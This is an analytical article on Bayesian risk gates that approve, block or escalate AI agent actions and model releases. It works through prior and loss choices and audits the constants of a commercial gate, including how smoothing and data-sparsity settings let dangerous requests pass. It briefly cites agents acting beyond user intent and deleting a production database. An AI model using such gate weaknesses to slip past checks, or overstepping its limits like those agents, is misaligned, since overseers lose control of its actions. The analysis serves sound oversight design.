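# Hand-set priors and loss functions in decision-theoretic AI risk gates

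## What a risk gate computes, and how two chosen numbers fix its threshold

A risk gate is a rule that uses an estimate of risk to approve an action or release of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, block it, or escalate it to a person for a decision. Many gates are based on Bayesian decision theory, the statistics of choice under uncertainty. Such a gate starts with a probability of harm, revises it on the evidence, assigns each kind of error a loss, meaning a number for how bad it would be, and picks the option with the lowest average loss. The method is decades old and hardly controversial, but it does not supply the starting probability or the losses. Someone has to choose these numbers, and often they are simply typed in by hand.

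Some gates check the individual actions of an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files or calling other software. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is an example. By default, it used to require the user's approval for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans. In this mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, each tool call passes through a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment.

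Other gates decide whether a developer releases a model at all. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how this works in other industries. A company compares its estimate of the risk with a limit it set beforehand, and if the estimate is too high, it adds safety measures and estimates again. In their example of a release decision, a company accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with the model's help. They think AI risk estimates are still too unreliable for this comparison alone to determine whether a model is released.

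Action gates and release gates use the same arithmetic. But developers can test the numbers in an action gate against experience much sooner, because a coding agent can produce thousands of actions in a day, while a developer makes a handful of release decisions in a year.

### From prior to posterior

The prior is the probability of harm before the gate takes the evidence at hand into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The link between them is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the action is harmful than if it is safe. The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and Bayes' theorem becomes a single multiplication:

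posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Published figures for auto mode give a real likelihood ratio. According to Anthropic figures relayed by the vendor Backslash Security, the classifier blocks 0.4% of legitimate actions and misses 17% of "overeager" ones, in which the agent tries to go beyond what the user intended. If we count overeager actions as harmful, a flag is 0.83 / 0.004, or about 207, times as probable for a harmful action as for a safe one. The absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.17 / 0.996, or about 0.17.

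Suppose, for illustration, that one action in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 83 of them, along with about 400 of the 99,900 safe ones. The probability that a flagged action is harmful is therefore 83 / 483, or 17%. If one action in a hundred were harmful, the same classifier's flag would mean a probability of 68%.

A classifier's score can also contain a prior, even if it looks like pure evidence. Many classifiers return a score between 0 and 1 that their makers call a probability of harm, and some vendors advertise these probabilities as calibrated. The prior in such a score is the share of harmful examples in the training data. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to correct the score when the share in actual use is different. The correction multiplies the score's odds by the prior odds in use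 and divides by the prior odds in training. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and safe actions returns 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of actions in use are harmful, the corrected odds are 9 × (1/99), or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. If 0.1% are harmful, the probability is under 1%. The correction is valid only if harmful actions in use resemble the harmful ones in training, and safe actions resemble the safe ones.

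A gate that learns from its own record needs more than a single number for the prior, because the prior must also set how quickly the estimate changes. The usual tool is the Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a rate. Its density at a rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), where a and b are positive numbers. Observing h harmful and s safe outcomes multiplies this expression by p^h × (1−p)^s. The exponents add, so the result is another Beta distribution, with a + h in place of a and b + s in place of b. The mean is a / (a + b), and the sum a + b is the prior weight, the number of observations the prior counts for.

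A Beta(1, 99) prior has a mean of 1% and a weight of 100, equivalent to 100 earlier outcomes of which one was harmful. After 200 safe actions it becomes Beta(1, 299), with a mean of 0.33%. One harmful action then nearly doubles the mean to 0.66%. A Beta(10, 990) prior also starts with a mean of 1%, but the same 200 safe actions lower it only to 0.83%. The two priors lead to the same initial decision, since expected loss depends on the rate only through its mean, but the second changes more slowly as outcomes accumulate.

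### The threshold with two actions

A probability of harm does not settle what to do. For that the gate needs a loss function, a table or formula with the cost of each decision under each outcome. The simplest version treats correct decisions as free:

| | Action is harmful | Action is safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | C_harm | 0 |
| Block | 0 | C_block |

The expected loss of a decision is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. Write p for the posterior probability of harm. Approving costs C_harm with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is p × C_harm. Blocking costs C_block only if the action was safe, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_block. The gate should approve when

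p × C_harm < (1 − p) × C_block

Moving the terms with p to the left gives p × (C_harm + C_block) < C_block, and dividing gives the rule:

approve when p < C_block / (C_block + C_harm)

The right-hand side is the threshold, the probability of harm at which the decision changes. It depends only on the loss ratio, C_harm / C_block, and equals 1 / (1 + loss ratio). The threshold is 50% at a loss ratio of 1, 9.1% at 10, and 0.99% at 100. This is why a sensible gate will often block actions that are almost certainly fine. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

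Conversely, anyone who blocks above a probability t acts as if the loss ratio were (1 − t) / t, even if they never wrote one down. If the developer in the bioweapon example tolerated a probability of at most 0.01% and weighed nothing else, it would be treating the bioweapon outcome as 9,999 times as bad as wrongly holding back a harmless model.

Real loss tables seldom assign zero loss to correct decisions, because a correct block still interrupts someone and a correct approval may bring in money. Elkan gives the general formula, which uses only the differences within each column: how much worse it is to block a safe action than to approve it, and how much worse it is to approve a harmful action than to block it. The four entries therefore reduce to one ratio. Multiplying every entry by a positive constant, or adding a constant to every entry, changes no decision. If either difference is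 zero or negative, one row of the table is never worse than the other, and the gate can give the same answer every time regardless of the evidence.

Elkan also warns against measuring a loss table's entries from different baselines. His example is a loan dataset that many researchers have used. Its table assigns a loss of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for turning away a customer who would have repaid, and 0 otherwise. The 5 is lost principal and the 1 is forgone profit. Four customers, one for each combination of decision and outcome, leave the bank 4 units poorer, while four customers who borrow and repay leave it 4 units richer. The difference is 8, but the table makes it 6. Individual decisions are unaffected, because the difference between lending and refusing is the same for each type of customer under the faulty table as under correct accounting. Both put the threshold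 for refusing a loan at a one-in-six chance of default. The error matters when someone adds up the losses, for instance to report what a gate has saved.

### Human review as a third action

Suppose the gate can also send a case to a person, at a cost of C_review however the case turns out, and suppose for the moment that the person always decides correctly. Approving beats review when p × C_harm < C_review. Blocking beats review when (1 − p) × C_block < C_review. So there are now two thresholds:

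approve when p < C_review / C_harm

block when p > 1 − C_review / C_block

If the loss is 1 for blocking a safe action (C_block), 100 for approving a harmful one (C_harm) and 0.1 for a review (C_review), the gate approves when the probability of harm is below 0.1%, blocks when it is above 90%, and sends everything in between to a person. The review range shrinks as C_review rises. It vanishes when C_review reaches C_harm × C_block / (C_harm + C_block), which is the expected loss at the threshold of a gate that can only approve or block. Here that is 0.99, so review stops being worthwhile only when its loss is nearly as large as that of blocking a safe action.

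The idea goes back to Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the optimal rule for pattern recognition systems that may decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states Chow's rule as abstaining when the expected risk of the system's best answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses the same comparison for an agent that can act or escalate but not block. It derives that the agent should act when its probability of being right is at least 1 − c_l / c_w, where c_l is the cost of the human's labour and c_w is the cost of an error. This is the lower of the two thresholds above, stated in terms of the probability of being right instead of the probability of harm.

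*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a more elaborate gate for agents that act on stored information. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss is at most the loss from abstaining and at most a separate loss limit, and only if the probability of exceeding that limit is small enough. Someone must choose the loss from abstaining, the loss limit, and the highest acceptable probability of exceeding it. Only the smaller of the first two numbers affects the expected-loss test. The agent can also run another check before it decides, which is worthwhile when the check is expected to avert more loss than it adds.

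A gate with three options may use only two of them, depending on the losses assigned to each. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) describes an agent that may act, escalate or abort. Escalating and aborting both remove the risk of catastrophe, and each has a fixed loss. If the gate simply minimises expected loss, it never chooses whichever of the two has the higher loss, because the other is always better. A review zone appears only if the loss from blocking differs between harmful and safe actions.

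The derivation's weakest assumption is that the reviewer never errs. According to Hyrax, another vendor, Anthropic published results in August 2026 in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

It is easy to put this into the formula. If the reviewer catches a share d of harmful actions and never blocks a safe one, review costs C_review plus p × (1 − d) × C_harm. The lower threshold rises to C_review / (d × C_harm), and the upper one falls to (C_block − C_review) / (C_block + (1 − d) × C_harm). With the same costs as before (1, 100 and 0.1), the review zone looks like this:

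| Share of harmful actions the reviewer catches | Approve below | Block above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.10% | 90% |
| 89% | 0.11% | 7.5% |
| 13.6% | 0.74% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 0.99% | 0.99% (no review zone) |

A reviewer with the testers' average record is worth consulting only in a narrow range around the two-action threshold, and one with a catch rate below about 10% is never worth consulting. Real reviewers might do better on a few well-chosen cases than on a long stream of prompts, which would widen the range again. Still, a gate that escalates everything between 0.1% and 90% is set for a perfect reviewer, and no real reviewer is perfect.

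*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats review as a workload problem and calculates what share of an agent's actions should go ahead unreviewed. In its model, the harm per unreviewed action grows with that share because errors build on earlier unchecked errors. For an agent whose harm per action is a third of the review cost, the best share is 78%, but only if the strength of error propagation is about 1.28 in the model's units. A strength of 2 would lower the best share to 50%.

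### The cut-off in odds

The two-action rule looks different once the prior is visible in it. A posterior probability above the threshold is the same thing as posterior odds above C_block / C_harm. Posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the gate blocks when

likelihood ratio × prior / (1 − prior) > C_block / C_harm

and dividing by the prior odds gives

block when likelihood ratio > (C_block / C_harm) × (1 − prior) / prior

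The left side of the inequality depends only on the evidence. The right side combines the chosen prior and losses into a single product, which is the threshold the evidence must exceed.

| Prior | Loss ratio | Threshold on the posterior | Cut-off on the likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 | 9.1% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99% | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.999 |
| 1% | 10 | 9.1% | 9.9 |
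| 0.1% | 100 | 0.99% | 9.99 |

A gate with a prior of 1% and a loss ratio of 100 makes almost the same decisions as one with a prior of 0.1% and a loss ratio of 1,000, even though their designers disagree tenfold about both how common harm is and how bad it is. The gates decide differently only when the likelihood ratio falls between 0.99 and 0.999, which almost never happens. Both block an action when there is no evidence either way, because a likelihood ratio of 1 is above both cut-offs. Yet their thresholds on the posterior differ by about a factor of ten, so comparing the published thresholds of two gates is uninformative unless the priors are also known.

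The chosen prior and loss ratio can matter even less when the evidence is coarse. On the error rates above, the auto mode classifier produces only two likelihood ratios, about 207 for a flag and about 0.17 for no flag. With any cut-off between those values, the gate blocks whatever is flagged and approves the rest. At a prior of 0.1%, any loss ratio from about 5 to about 5,800 gives this result.

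### Why decisions do not reveal the prior

Suppose a team's gate, with a prior of 1% and a loss ratio of 100, blocks more than its users will tolerate, so the team wants to raise the cut-off from about 1 to about 10. It can lower either the prior to 0.1% or the loss ratio to 10. The table shows that the results are practically the same, and nobody watching the gate at work could tell which change the team made. But lowering the prior is a factual claim that harm is rarer than the team used to think, while lowering the loss ratio is an admission that the team now minds harm less, relative to inconvenience. A designer who would rather not make that admission can get practically the same gate by lowering the prior instead.

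Adding a review option creates a second threshold to observe, but it still does not expose the difference. Suppose the gate from the review example has a prior of 1%, costs of 100, 1 and 0.1, and a perfect reviewer, as before. In units of one review, a harmful approval costs 1,000 and a wrongful block costs 10. The gate approves when the likelihood ratio is below 0.099 and blocks when it is above 891. A gate with a prior of 10% has the same two cut-offs if a harmful approval costs about 92 reviews and a wrongful block costs 100. The two gates therefore make the same decision in every case, even though the first designer thinks letting harm through is a hundred times worse than blocking something safe and the second thinks it is slightly less bad.

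This is an instance of a general result about rational choice. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof. Let p(s) be a person's probability for each possible state of the world s, and u the utility, or value, of what the person gets in that state. Expected utility is the sum of p(s) × u over all states. Pick any other probabilities q(s), as long as none of them is zero, and multiply the utilities in each state by p(s) / q(s). Then

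sum of p(s) × u = sum of q(s) × [p(s) / q(s)] × u

Every option keeps the same expected utility, so every choice stays the same. Baccelli's example is a person who is indifferent between winning a prize if an event happens and winning it if the event does not. These choices fit a probability of 1/2 for the event, which is the natural reading, but they fit a probability of 1/3 just as well if prizes are worth twice as much to the person when the event happens.

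The field's classical theorem, proved by Leonard Savage in the 1950s, seems to recover a unique probability from a person's choices. The probability is unique only if we assume that a given outcome is worth the same in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that the axioms do not imply this assumption and that it has no behavioural content, so infinitely many priors are consistent with the same preferences. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane illustrated the problem in 1990 with an example, retold by Baccelli, of two currencies whose exchange rate depends on which event occurs. The probabilities computed from a person's choices differ depending on which currency the payments are in. In *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2011) extended the point to statistical loss functions, which people usually write as pure numbers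 without asking what units the loss will come in.

The classical assumption does not help with a risk gate anyway. The loss from a harmful approval arises only if the action is harmful, and the loss from a wrongful block only if it is safe, so the two columns of the loss table share no outcome that would link their scales.

Herman Rubin went further in 1987 and asked whether rational behaviour requires a separate prior. Wechsler (1991) explains the argument in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*. Rubin looked for axioms weak enough to permit consistent behaviour that was not Bayesian, but he still ended up with a weighted sum of utilities, one for each state of the world. The weights need not be probabilities, however. The scale of the utilities within a state is arbitrary, so each weight is a probability multiplied by an arbitrary scale factor, and the axioms give no way to separate the two.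 Wechsler compares this to adding up several people's preferences without knowing how their scales relate. On Rubin's view, a gate needs only coherent weights. That is true, but a regulator or customer usually wants to know more about a gate than whether its weights are coherent.

Asking the designers for their probabilities may not reveal what they believe, even if they are paid for accuracy. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective probability, argued that small enough payments make the distortion from people's attitudes to money negligible. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that the expert's fortune must also be independent of the event in question. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999), which reprints a 1988 article by Kadane and Winkler, finds that lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes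 all work if the expert values money linearly. If the expert doesn't, and has another stake in the event, all three can produce a number that differs from what the expert believes. This can happen when an engineer whose bonus depends on a launch is asked how likely the launch is to do harm.

Separating beliefs from values therefore requires information beyond the decisions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this for language models by controlling the belief externally. They gave eight models prediction tasks, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, and then asked each model whether to implement its prediction or escalate it. Each case came with a statement of how accurate a simple statistical rule was on cases of that type. By varying the stated accuracy, the researchers found the level at which each model escalated half the time. This threshold ranged from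 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for two models, which on the fitted line would escalate more than half the time even when certain to be right. The researchers then withheld the accuracy statement and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. These self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, compared with true averages of 75% to 80%, and had little relation to the thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, was overconfident but still escalated often.

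The method works only if a model adopts the stated accuracy as its own belief, and the model's decisions cannot confirm that it does. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju themselves show that a constant bias in an agent's confidence has exactly the same effect as shifting its threshold by that amount, so without some such assumption, an observer cannot tell from the agent's decisions which of the two occurred.

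An observer who knows that two gates have fixed losses and Beta priors can also tell them apart by how their cut-offs change after a harmful action. Suppose the first gate has a Beta(1, 99) prior and a loss ratio of 100, and the second has a Beta(0.1, 99.9) prior and a loss ratio of 1,000. Their cut-offs start at 0.99 and 0.999, and both rise to about 11 after 1,000 safe actions, so a long clean record does not distinguish the gates. One harmful action then lowers the first gate's cut-off to 5.5 and the second's to 1.0. The second falls further because its prior counts only a tenth of a harmful outcome, while the first gate's prior counts a whole one, so a single harmful outcome raises the second gate's estimate of risk by a much larger factor.

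### What the formula still contributes

The formula is still useful, and its main practical benefit is consistency across cases. In Elkan's credit card example, the losses depend on the size of the payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. Under the rule, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 15.5%, a $1,000 payment above 3.8%, and a $10,000 payment above 2.1%. Few people would guess these thresholds, but they all follow from a few judgements that the bank makes once. If a judgement is wrong, correcting it corrects every threshold.

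Language models benefit from the explicit calculation too. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and the share of its decisions that were right for that ratio rose from 62% to 64%. With extended reasoning also switched on, the share was 79%. When they trained the model to write out the expected loss and compare it with the loss from escalating, it made the right choice essentially every time, including on a dataset it had not seen in training. A loss ratio in a prompt may therefore have almost no effect on what an agent does, so it is worth checking that the agent uses the number in a calculation.

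The formula also produces numbers that other people can dispute. Suppose a gate's designer states that one action in a thousand is harmful and that harm is a hundred times as bad as an interruption. Incident records might contradict the first number, and the people who would bear the harm might reject the second. They would find little to argue with in a bare rule such as "block above 1%". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says its own figures "depend on parameters any reader can change". The constants in the Agentic Reliability Framework, a gate for AI agents, are also published, so readers can dispute them in the same way.

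Disclosure helps only if critics look at both numbers. One argument Koessler and colleagues give for setting risk thresholds in advance is that it prevents motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. One argument they give against it is that it creates an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. The odds form shows why that incentive is hard to remove. A company that has publicly committed to a threshold can't raise it unnoticed, but lowering the prior has the same effect on the decision and looks like a finding.

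## A published gate examined constant by constant

The Agentic Reliability Framework (ARF) is a commercial gate that reviews requests to change cloud infrastructure, such as creating a database, granting access or altering a service's configuration, and recommends approval, denial or escalation to a person. The engine is proprietary. According to ARF's *Govern every AI decision*, a deployment costs at least $50,000 and the public sandbox returns only mock responses. But the vendor also publishes a specification with the formulas and most of the default constants, and states that the engine follows it. Anyone can therefore calculate by hand what the defaults would do.

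### From a request to three losses

The gate sorts requests into categories. For each category, it keeps a Beta distribution for the failure rate and updates it after every success or failure. The mean of that distribution is the first of three risk estimates. The second comes from a logistic regression that predicts failure from features such as the time of day, the user's role and the environment. The third pools the categories and pulls each category's estimate towards the overall average.

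According to ARF's *Mathematical Foundations*, the weights in the blend depend on n, the number of recorded outcomes. The regression's weight is n/1000, capped at 0.6. The pooled estimate's weight is at most n/100 and never above 0.3, and the category's own estimate gets the rest. The regression gains weight as outcomes accumulate, whether or not it predicted them well. The gate then multiplies the blend by a factor for environment, cost and policy violations. The specification gives no values for this factor.

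The next step is smoothing. Instead of the new risk reading, the gate uses a running average:

smoothed risk = 0.9 × previous smoothed risk + 0.1 × new reading

ARF's *Governance Loop* then defines a loss for each option. With the default constants filled in, the losses are:

approve: 10 × risk + 5 × revenue loss + 2 × forecast risk + 5 × variance

deny: 8 × (1 − risk) + 3 × opportunity value

escalate: 2 + 4 × uncertainty

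Risk is the smoothed risk, variance is the variance of the category's Beta distribution, and uncertainty is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the gate has less information. The gate recommends the option with the smallest loss unless one of two rules applies. Any policy violation leads to denial, and otherwise an uncertainty score above 0.5 leads to escalation.

ARF sets a loss of 10 for a "false positive", which it defines as approving a risky action, and a loss of 8 for a "false negative". People who build harm detectors usually use these terms the other way round, so customers should read the definitions before changing the defaults.

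The first formula is not strictly an expected loss. It adds the estimated revenue loss in full, however unlikely failure is, and doesn't specify a unit for that estimate. If the unit were dollars, the revenue term would far outweigh the other terms. The formula also includes a variance term, although expected loss depends on a failure rate only through its mean. This term is tiny, starting at 0.06 for database changes. The calculations below set the revenue, forecast, variance and opportunity terms to zero. The first three can only raise the calculated loss from approval, so the full formula never approves a request that the shortened one would not.

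### The reasons behind the defaults

| Constant | Default | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss from approving a risky action | 10 | "Real business trade-offs"; larger than the next entry to penalise risky approvals more |
| Loss from denying a safe action | 8 | The same |
| Loss from human review | 2 | Only the general phrase about trade-offs |
| Weight of uncertainty in the loss from review | 4 | Only the general phrase about trade-offs |
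| Smoothing factor | 0.9 | Stops one unusual session from dominating; no reason for the value |
| Uncertainty score that forces review | 0.5 | None for the value |
| Decay of data sparsity per past record | 0.05 | None for the value |
| Maximum weights in the blend | 0.6 and 0.3 | None for the values |
| Prior for database changes | Beta(1.5, 8) | Deliberately pessimistic, to counter optimism bias and keep early decisions safe |

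Nearly all of these parameters are hand-set, meaning that someone chose them without a recorded derivation from data, elicitation or stated preferences. ARF's remark about trade-offs in its design philosophy explains why the first cost is larger than the second, but not why it is 25% larger rather than a hundred times larger. If review were not an option, these two costs would put the threshold at 8/18, or 44%.

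The costs also fit badly with the vendor's own estimate of incident losses. *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI*, a slide deck by ARF's founder, Petter, puts the typical loss from a silent AI incident above $100,000. If the 10 units charged for approving an action that fails stand for $100,000, one unit is $10,000, so wrongly denying a safe request costs $80,000 and a single human review costs $20,000. If a review instead costs $100, a unit is $50, and approving an action that fails costs $500. Most failed changes presumably cost much less than the incidents in the slide deck, but the default cost is 10 for all of them, and only the revenue term could make their costs differ.

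The prior for database changes has a mean of 15.8% and a weight of 9.5 observations. ARF describes its priors as "expert-elicited" but names no experts and no procedure. It makes them pessimistic for "high-impact categories", which puts the severity of a failure into its probability. A failed database change may well be worse than other failures, but the loss should account for that. The pessimism also conflicts with ARF's *Core Concepts (Canonical)*, which defines the risk score as a "calibrated failure probability", one that matches observed frequencies. A prior set too high on purpose makes the score too high until there are enough records to outweigh it.

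The pooled estimate uses a different prior, centred on a 50% failure rate because both parameters of its Beta distribution have the same starting distribution. The gate gives this estimate no weight until outcomes arrive, which limits the prior's effect, but the specification doesn't explain why one part of the gate starts at 16% and another at 50%.

### How uncertainty moves the thresholds

Approval beats review when 10 × risk is less than 2 + 4 × uncertainty, and denial beats review when 8 × (1 − risk) is. Solving each inequality for the risk gives:

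approve when risk < 0.2 + 0.4 × uncertainty

deny when risk > 0.75 − 0.5 × uncertainty

| Uncertainty score | Loss from review | Approve below | Deny above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Just above 0.5 | Not compared | Never | Policy violations only |

With no uncertainty, the gate allows any request with a probability of failure below 0.20 and sends those between 0.20 and 0.75 to a person. As uncertainty rises to 0.5, the review zone shrinks from 55 percentage points to 10, because the formula adds uncertainty to the loss for review. Above 0.5, the separate rule sends every request that breaks no policy to review. Without that rule, the review zone would disappear at an uncertainty score of about 0.61.

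The gate responds oddly to rising uncertainty. It escalates a request with a risk of 0.3 when uncertainty is zero, approves it when uncertainty is between 0.25 and 0.5, and escalates it again above 0.5. A request with a risk of 0.6 goes from review to denial and back to review.

ARF describes uncertainty as a reason "to escalate, not to guess", but below 0.5 the formula has the opposite effect. Raising the loss for review as uncertainty grows has some justification, since a reviewer may need longer for an unclear case and may still get it wrong. But unclear cases are also where a second opinion is most useful.

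ARF also states that it never uses fixed probability thresholds, and its *Design & Architectural Decisions* calls expected loss "strictly more expressive" than such thresholds. The second claim is fair, because the thresholds implied by expected loss can change with uncertainty and with the terms left out here. The first is harder to defend, because fixed costs imply fixed thresholds at any given level of uncertainty, and the limit of 0.5 on the uncertainty score is also a fixed threshold.

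The project has also published a plain threshold rule. ARF's *Agentic Reliability Framework*, a summary on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives it as approval below a failure probability of 0.2, denial above 0.8 and escalation in between. At zero uncertainty, the default costs imply the same lower threshold but an upper one of 0.75. To get 0.8 from the loss formulas, the loss from denying a safe action would have to be 10, the same as the loss from approving an unsafe one, instead of 8. The simple rule therefore treats the two errors as equally bad. ARF justifies only one relationship between its costs, that the loss of 10 should be larger than the loss of 8, and this changes the decision only for risks between 0.75 and 0.80, where the cost formula denies and the simple rule escalates. The match at 0.2 may be a coincidence, or someone may have started with round thresholds and found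 costs to fit, but nothing in the specification settles this.

### A dangerous request after a quiet spell

Suppose a service has a smoothed risk of 0.1, and the next request gets a risk reading of 0.9. The new smoothed risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. With no uncertainty, approval has a loss of 1.8, review 2 and denial 6.56, so the gate approves the request. Without smoothing, the losses would be 9, 2 and 0.8, and the gate would deny it. Even if the reading were 1, meaning certain failure, the smoothed risk would be only 0.19 and the gate would still approve. If the readings stay at 0.9, the gate starts sending requests to review at the second request, when the smoothed risk is 0.252, and starts denying them at the sixteenth.

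ARF uses smoothing so that a single outlier does not dominate. That makes sense for monitoring a service's health, where one strange reading is often noise, but in a gate for actions the outlier is often the request that someone needs to stop. The average also appears to be taken per affected service rather than per type of action. If so, a series of routine requests would lower the score of a destructive one. Petter's own examples of why companies need a gate include a coding agent that deleted a production database and its backups in nine seconds.

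Smoothing is also hard to reconcile with two other claims. ARF describes its core scoring as stateless, and the vendor, ARF AI, promises identical decisions for identical inputs. But at zero uncertainty, the gate denies the 0.9 request if it is the first for its service and approves it after a period of low scores. The promise is true only if the previous score counts as an input.

### Fourteen records

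The uncertainty score has three components: the risk that a model's output is invented (hallucination), the uncertainty of the forecasts, and data sparsity. The gate combines them as

uncertainty = 1 − (1 − hallucination) × (1 − forecast uncertainty) × (1 − sparsity)

where sparsity is e^(−0.05 × n) for n past records. With no records it is 1, which forces review. If the other two components are zero, forced review ends once e^(−0.05 × n) is no longer above 0.5, so n must be at least ln 2 / 0.05 = 13.9. The fourteenth record is therefore enough. A constant of 0.01 would have kept forced review going until the seventieth record, and a constant of 0.1 only until the seventh.

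This constant contributes more to the gate's early caution than the pessimistic prior, whose mean of 15.8% is below the approval threshold even at zero uncertainty. It also interacts badly with the loss from review, making the gate more lenient when it has less data. Suppose half of 14 past database changes failed. The prior becomes Beta(8.5, 15), with a mean of 36%. The uncertainty score is still 0.497, so review has a loss of 3.99 and approval a loss of 3.62. If the gate uses the category's own estimate without smoothing, it approves the fifteenth change. With 100 records and the same 36% estimate, the loss from review would be 2.03, and the request would go to a person.

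### The sample outputs

ARF publishes an example of a complete decision. The risk is 0.38, the uncertainty score is 0.45, the losses are 18.2 for approval, 12.7 for denial and 11.5 for escalation, and the recommendation is to escalate. But the formula and defaults on the same page give an escalation loss of 2 + 4 × 0.45 = 3.8. With those defaults, the escalation loss can't exceed 6 at any uncertainty score. The other two losses are possible with a suitable revenue loss and opportunity value.

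The printed uncertainty score of 0.45 also does not match its components. The example lists them as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which combine to 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.496. This puts the score 0.004 below the limit of 0.5, rather than 0.05 below it.

Escalating to review still has the lowest loss under the defaults, at 3.8 or 3.98, compared with at least 4.96 for denial and at least 4.3 for approval once the example's forecast risk of 0.25 is included. The example may also come from a deployment with different costs, although the page doesn't mention one. But ARF's *Psychological Foundations* repeats the same three losses and explains the escalation differently, saying that an uncertainty of 0.45 exceeds the limit of 0.3 (the default is 0.5).

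A third example, in Petter's slides, is a request to delete a production snapshot, which the gate escalates with a risk score of 0.94. With the default settings, denying the request has a loss of 0.48 and review has a loss of at least 2, so the gate should deny it unless the uncertainty score is above 0.5. The record does not include that score. The examples may all be careless illustrations rather than faults in the engine. But worked examples are the easiest part of a specification to check, and these are the only decisions by the gate that outsiders can compare with its formulas.

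### What the defaults leave out

Enterprise customers can override ARF's defaults. Raising the loss for a risky approval from 10 to 200 lowers the approval threshold at zero uncertainty from 20% to 1%. The smoothed risk of 0.18 in the earlier example would then lead to review. Under the database prior alone, every change would go to a person until the category had 141 successes and no failures. ARF suggests that companies simulate the gate's feedback loops to tune the losses, but gives no procedure or results.

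An optional setting, off by default, replaces the average loss from approval with the average over the worst 5% of failure rates drawn from the category's Beta distribution. For the database prior, this raises the loss from about 1.6 to about 4.5, so a first decision that would have been an approval under the default loss values becomes an escalation, even at zero uncertainty. The setting also bypasses the smoothing, since it takes failure rates directly from the Beta distribution.

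Policy rules come before this arithmetic, so a rule against deleting production databases would stop such a request whatever its smoothed risk. ARF lists further checks that the enterprise version can enforce, including whether an action can be reversed. A well-written set of rules might catch most of the dangerous cases above, but then the rules would provide the protection and the loss formula would sort the remaining cases.

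The vendor says the engine keeps calibration diagnostics, which compare predicted risks with outcomes, but it does not publish them. Petter claims that a predicted risk of 1% means an actual failure rate of 1%, and cites 54 out of 54 tests. The slides describe these as pressure tests of edge cases, concurrency and large-scale data, which sounds like a check that the software works rather than that its probabilities are right. According to ARF, the gate records human overrides as outcomes, so its record of "failures" may partly reflect what reviewers thought of a request rather than what happened after it.

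### Loss limits in two research designs

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose a general architecture for governing AI agents. They define the risk of an action as the probability of harm × its impact × exposure, where exposure measures how many assets or people the action affects. A control policy then combines risk with confidence, reversibility, authority and the applicable rules to select one of six responses, from proceeding to terminating. The typical conditions for these responses are verbal, such as "acceptable" residual uncertainty. Sharma and Shah call the formula schematic, and they give no scales for impact or exposure and no numerical limit on risk. Doubling the impact scale doubles every risk score, so a limit on risk is meaningless until whoever builds the gate fixes the scales.

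The gate in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* decides whether an agent may act on stored information, and more of its numbers come from data. The researchers sorted failures into four types, such as sending something to the wrong recipient, and fitted the loss weights for three of them to 2,240 simulated training cases. They used 640 development cases to choose the limits, then fixed them before testing on another 640. In the main test, abstaining has a loss of 1, the limit on expected loss is 0.5, and the probability of exceeding that limit may be at most 5%.

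They also varied the settings and published the results. With checking costs weighted as in the main test, loss limits of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 gave identical results, and no harmful action got through. At a limit of 1, the gate performed exactly like one that approves everything, letting harmful actions through in two-thirds of cases.

The probabilities mattered just as much. With raw confidence scores instead of calibrated probabilities, the gate let harmful actions through in 66% of cases, compared with none after calibration on the full training data. For AppWorld, a second simulated environment, the researchers recalibrated the probabilities and transferred only the core of the decision rule. Harmful actions got through in 7.9% of cases, compared with 19% without a gate.

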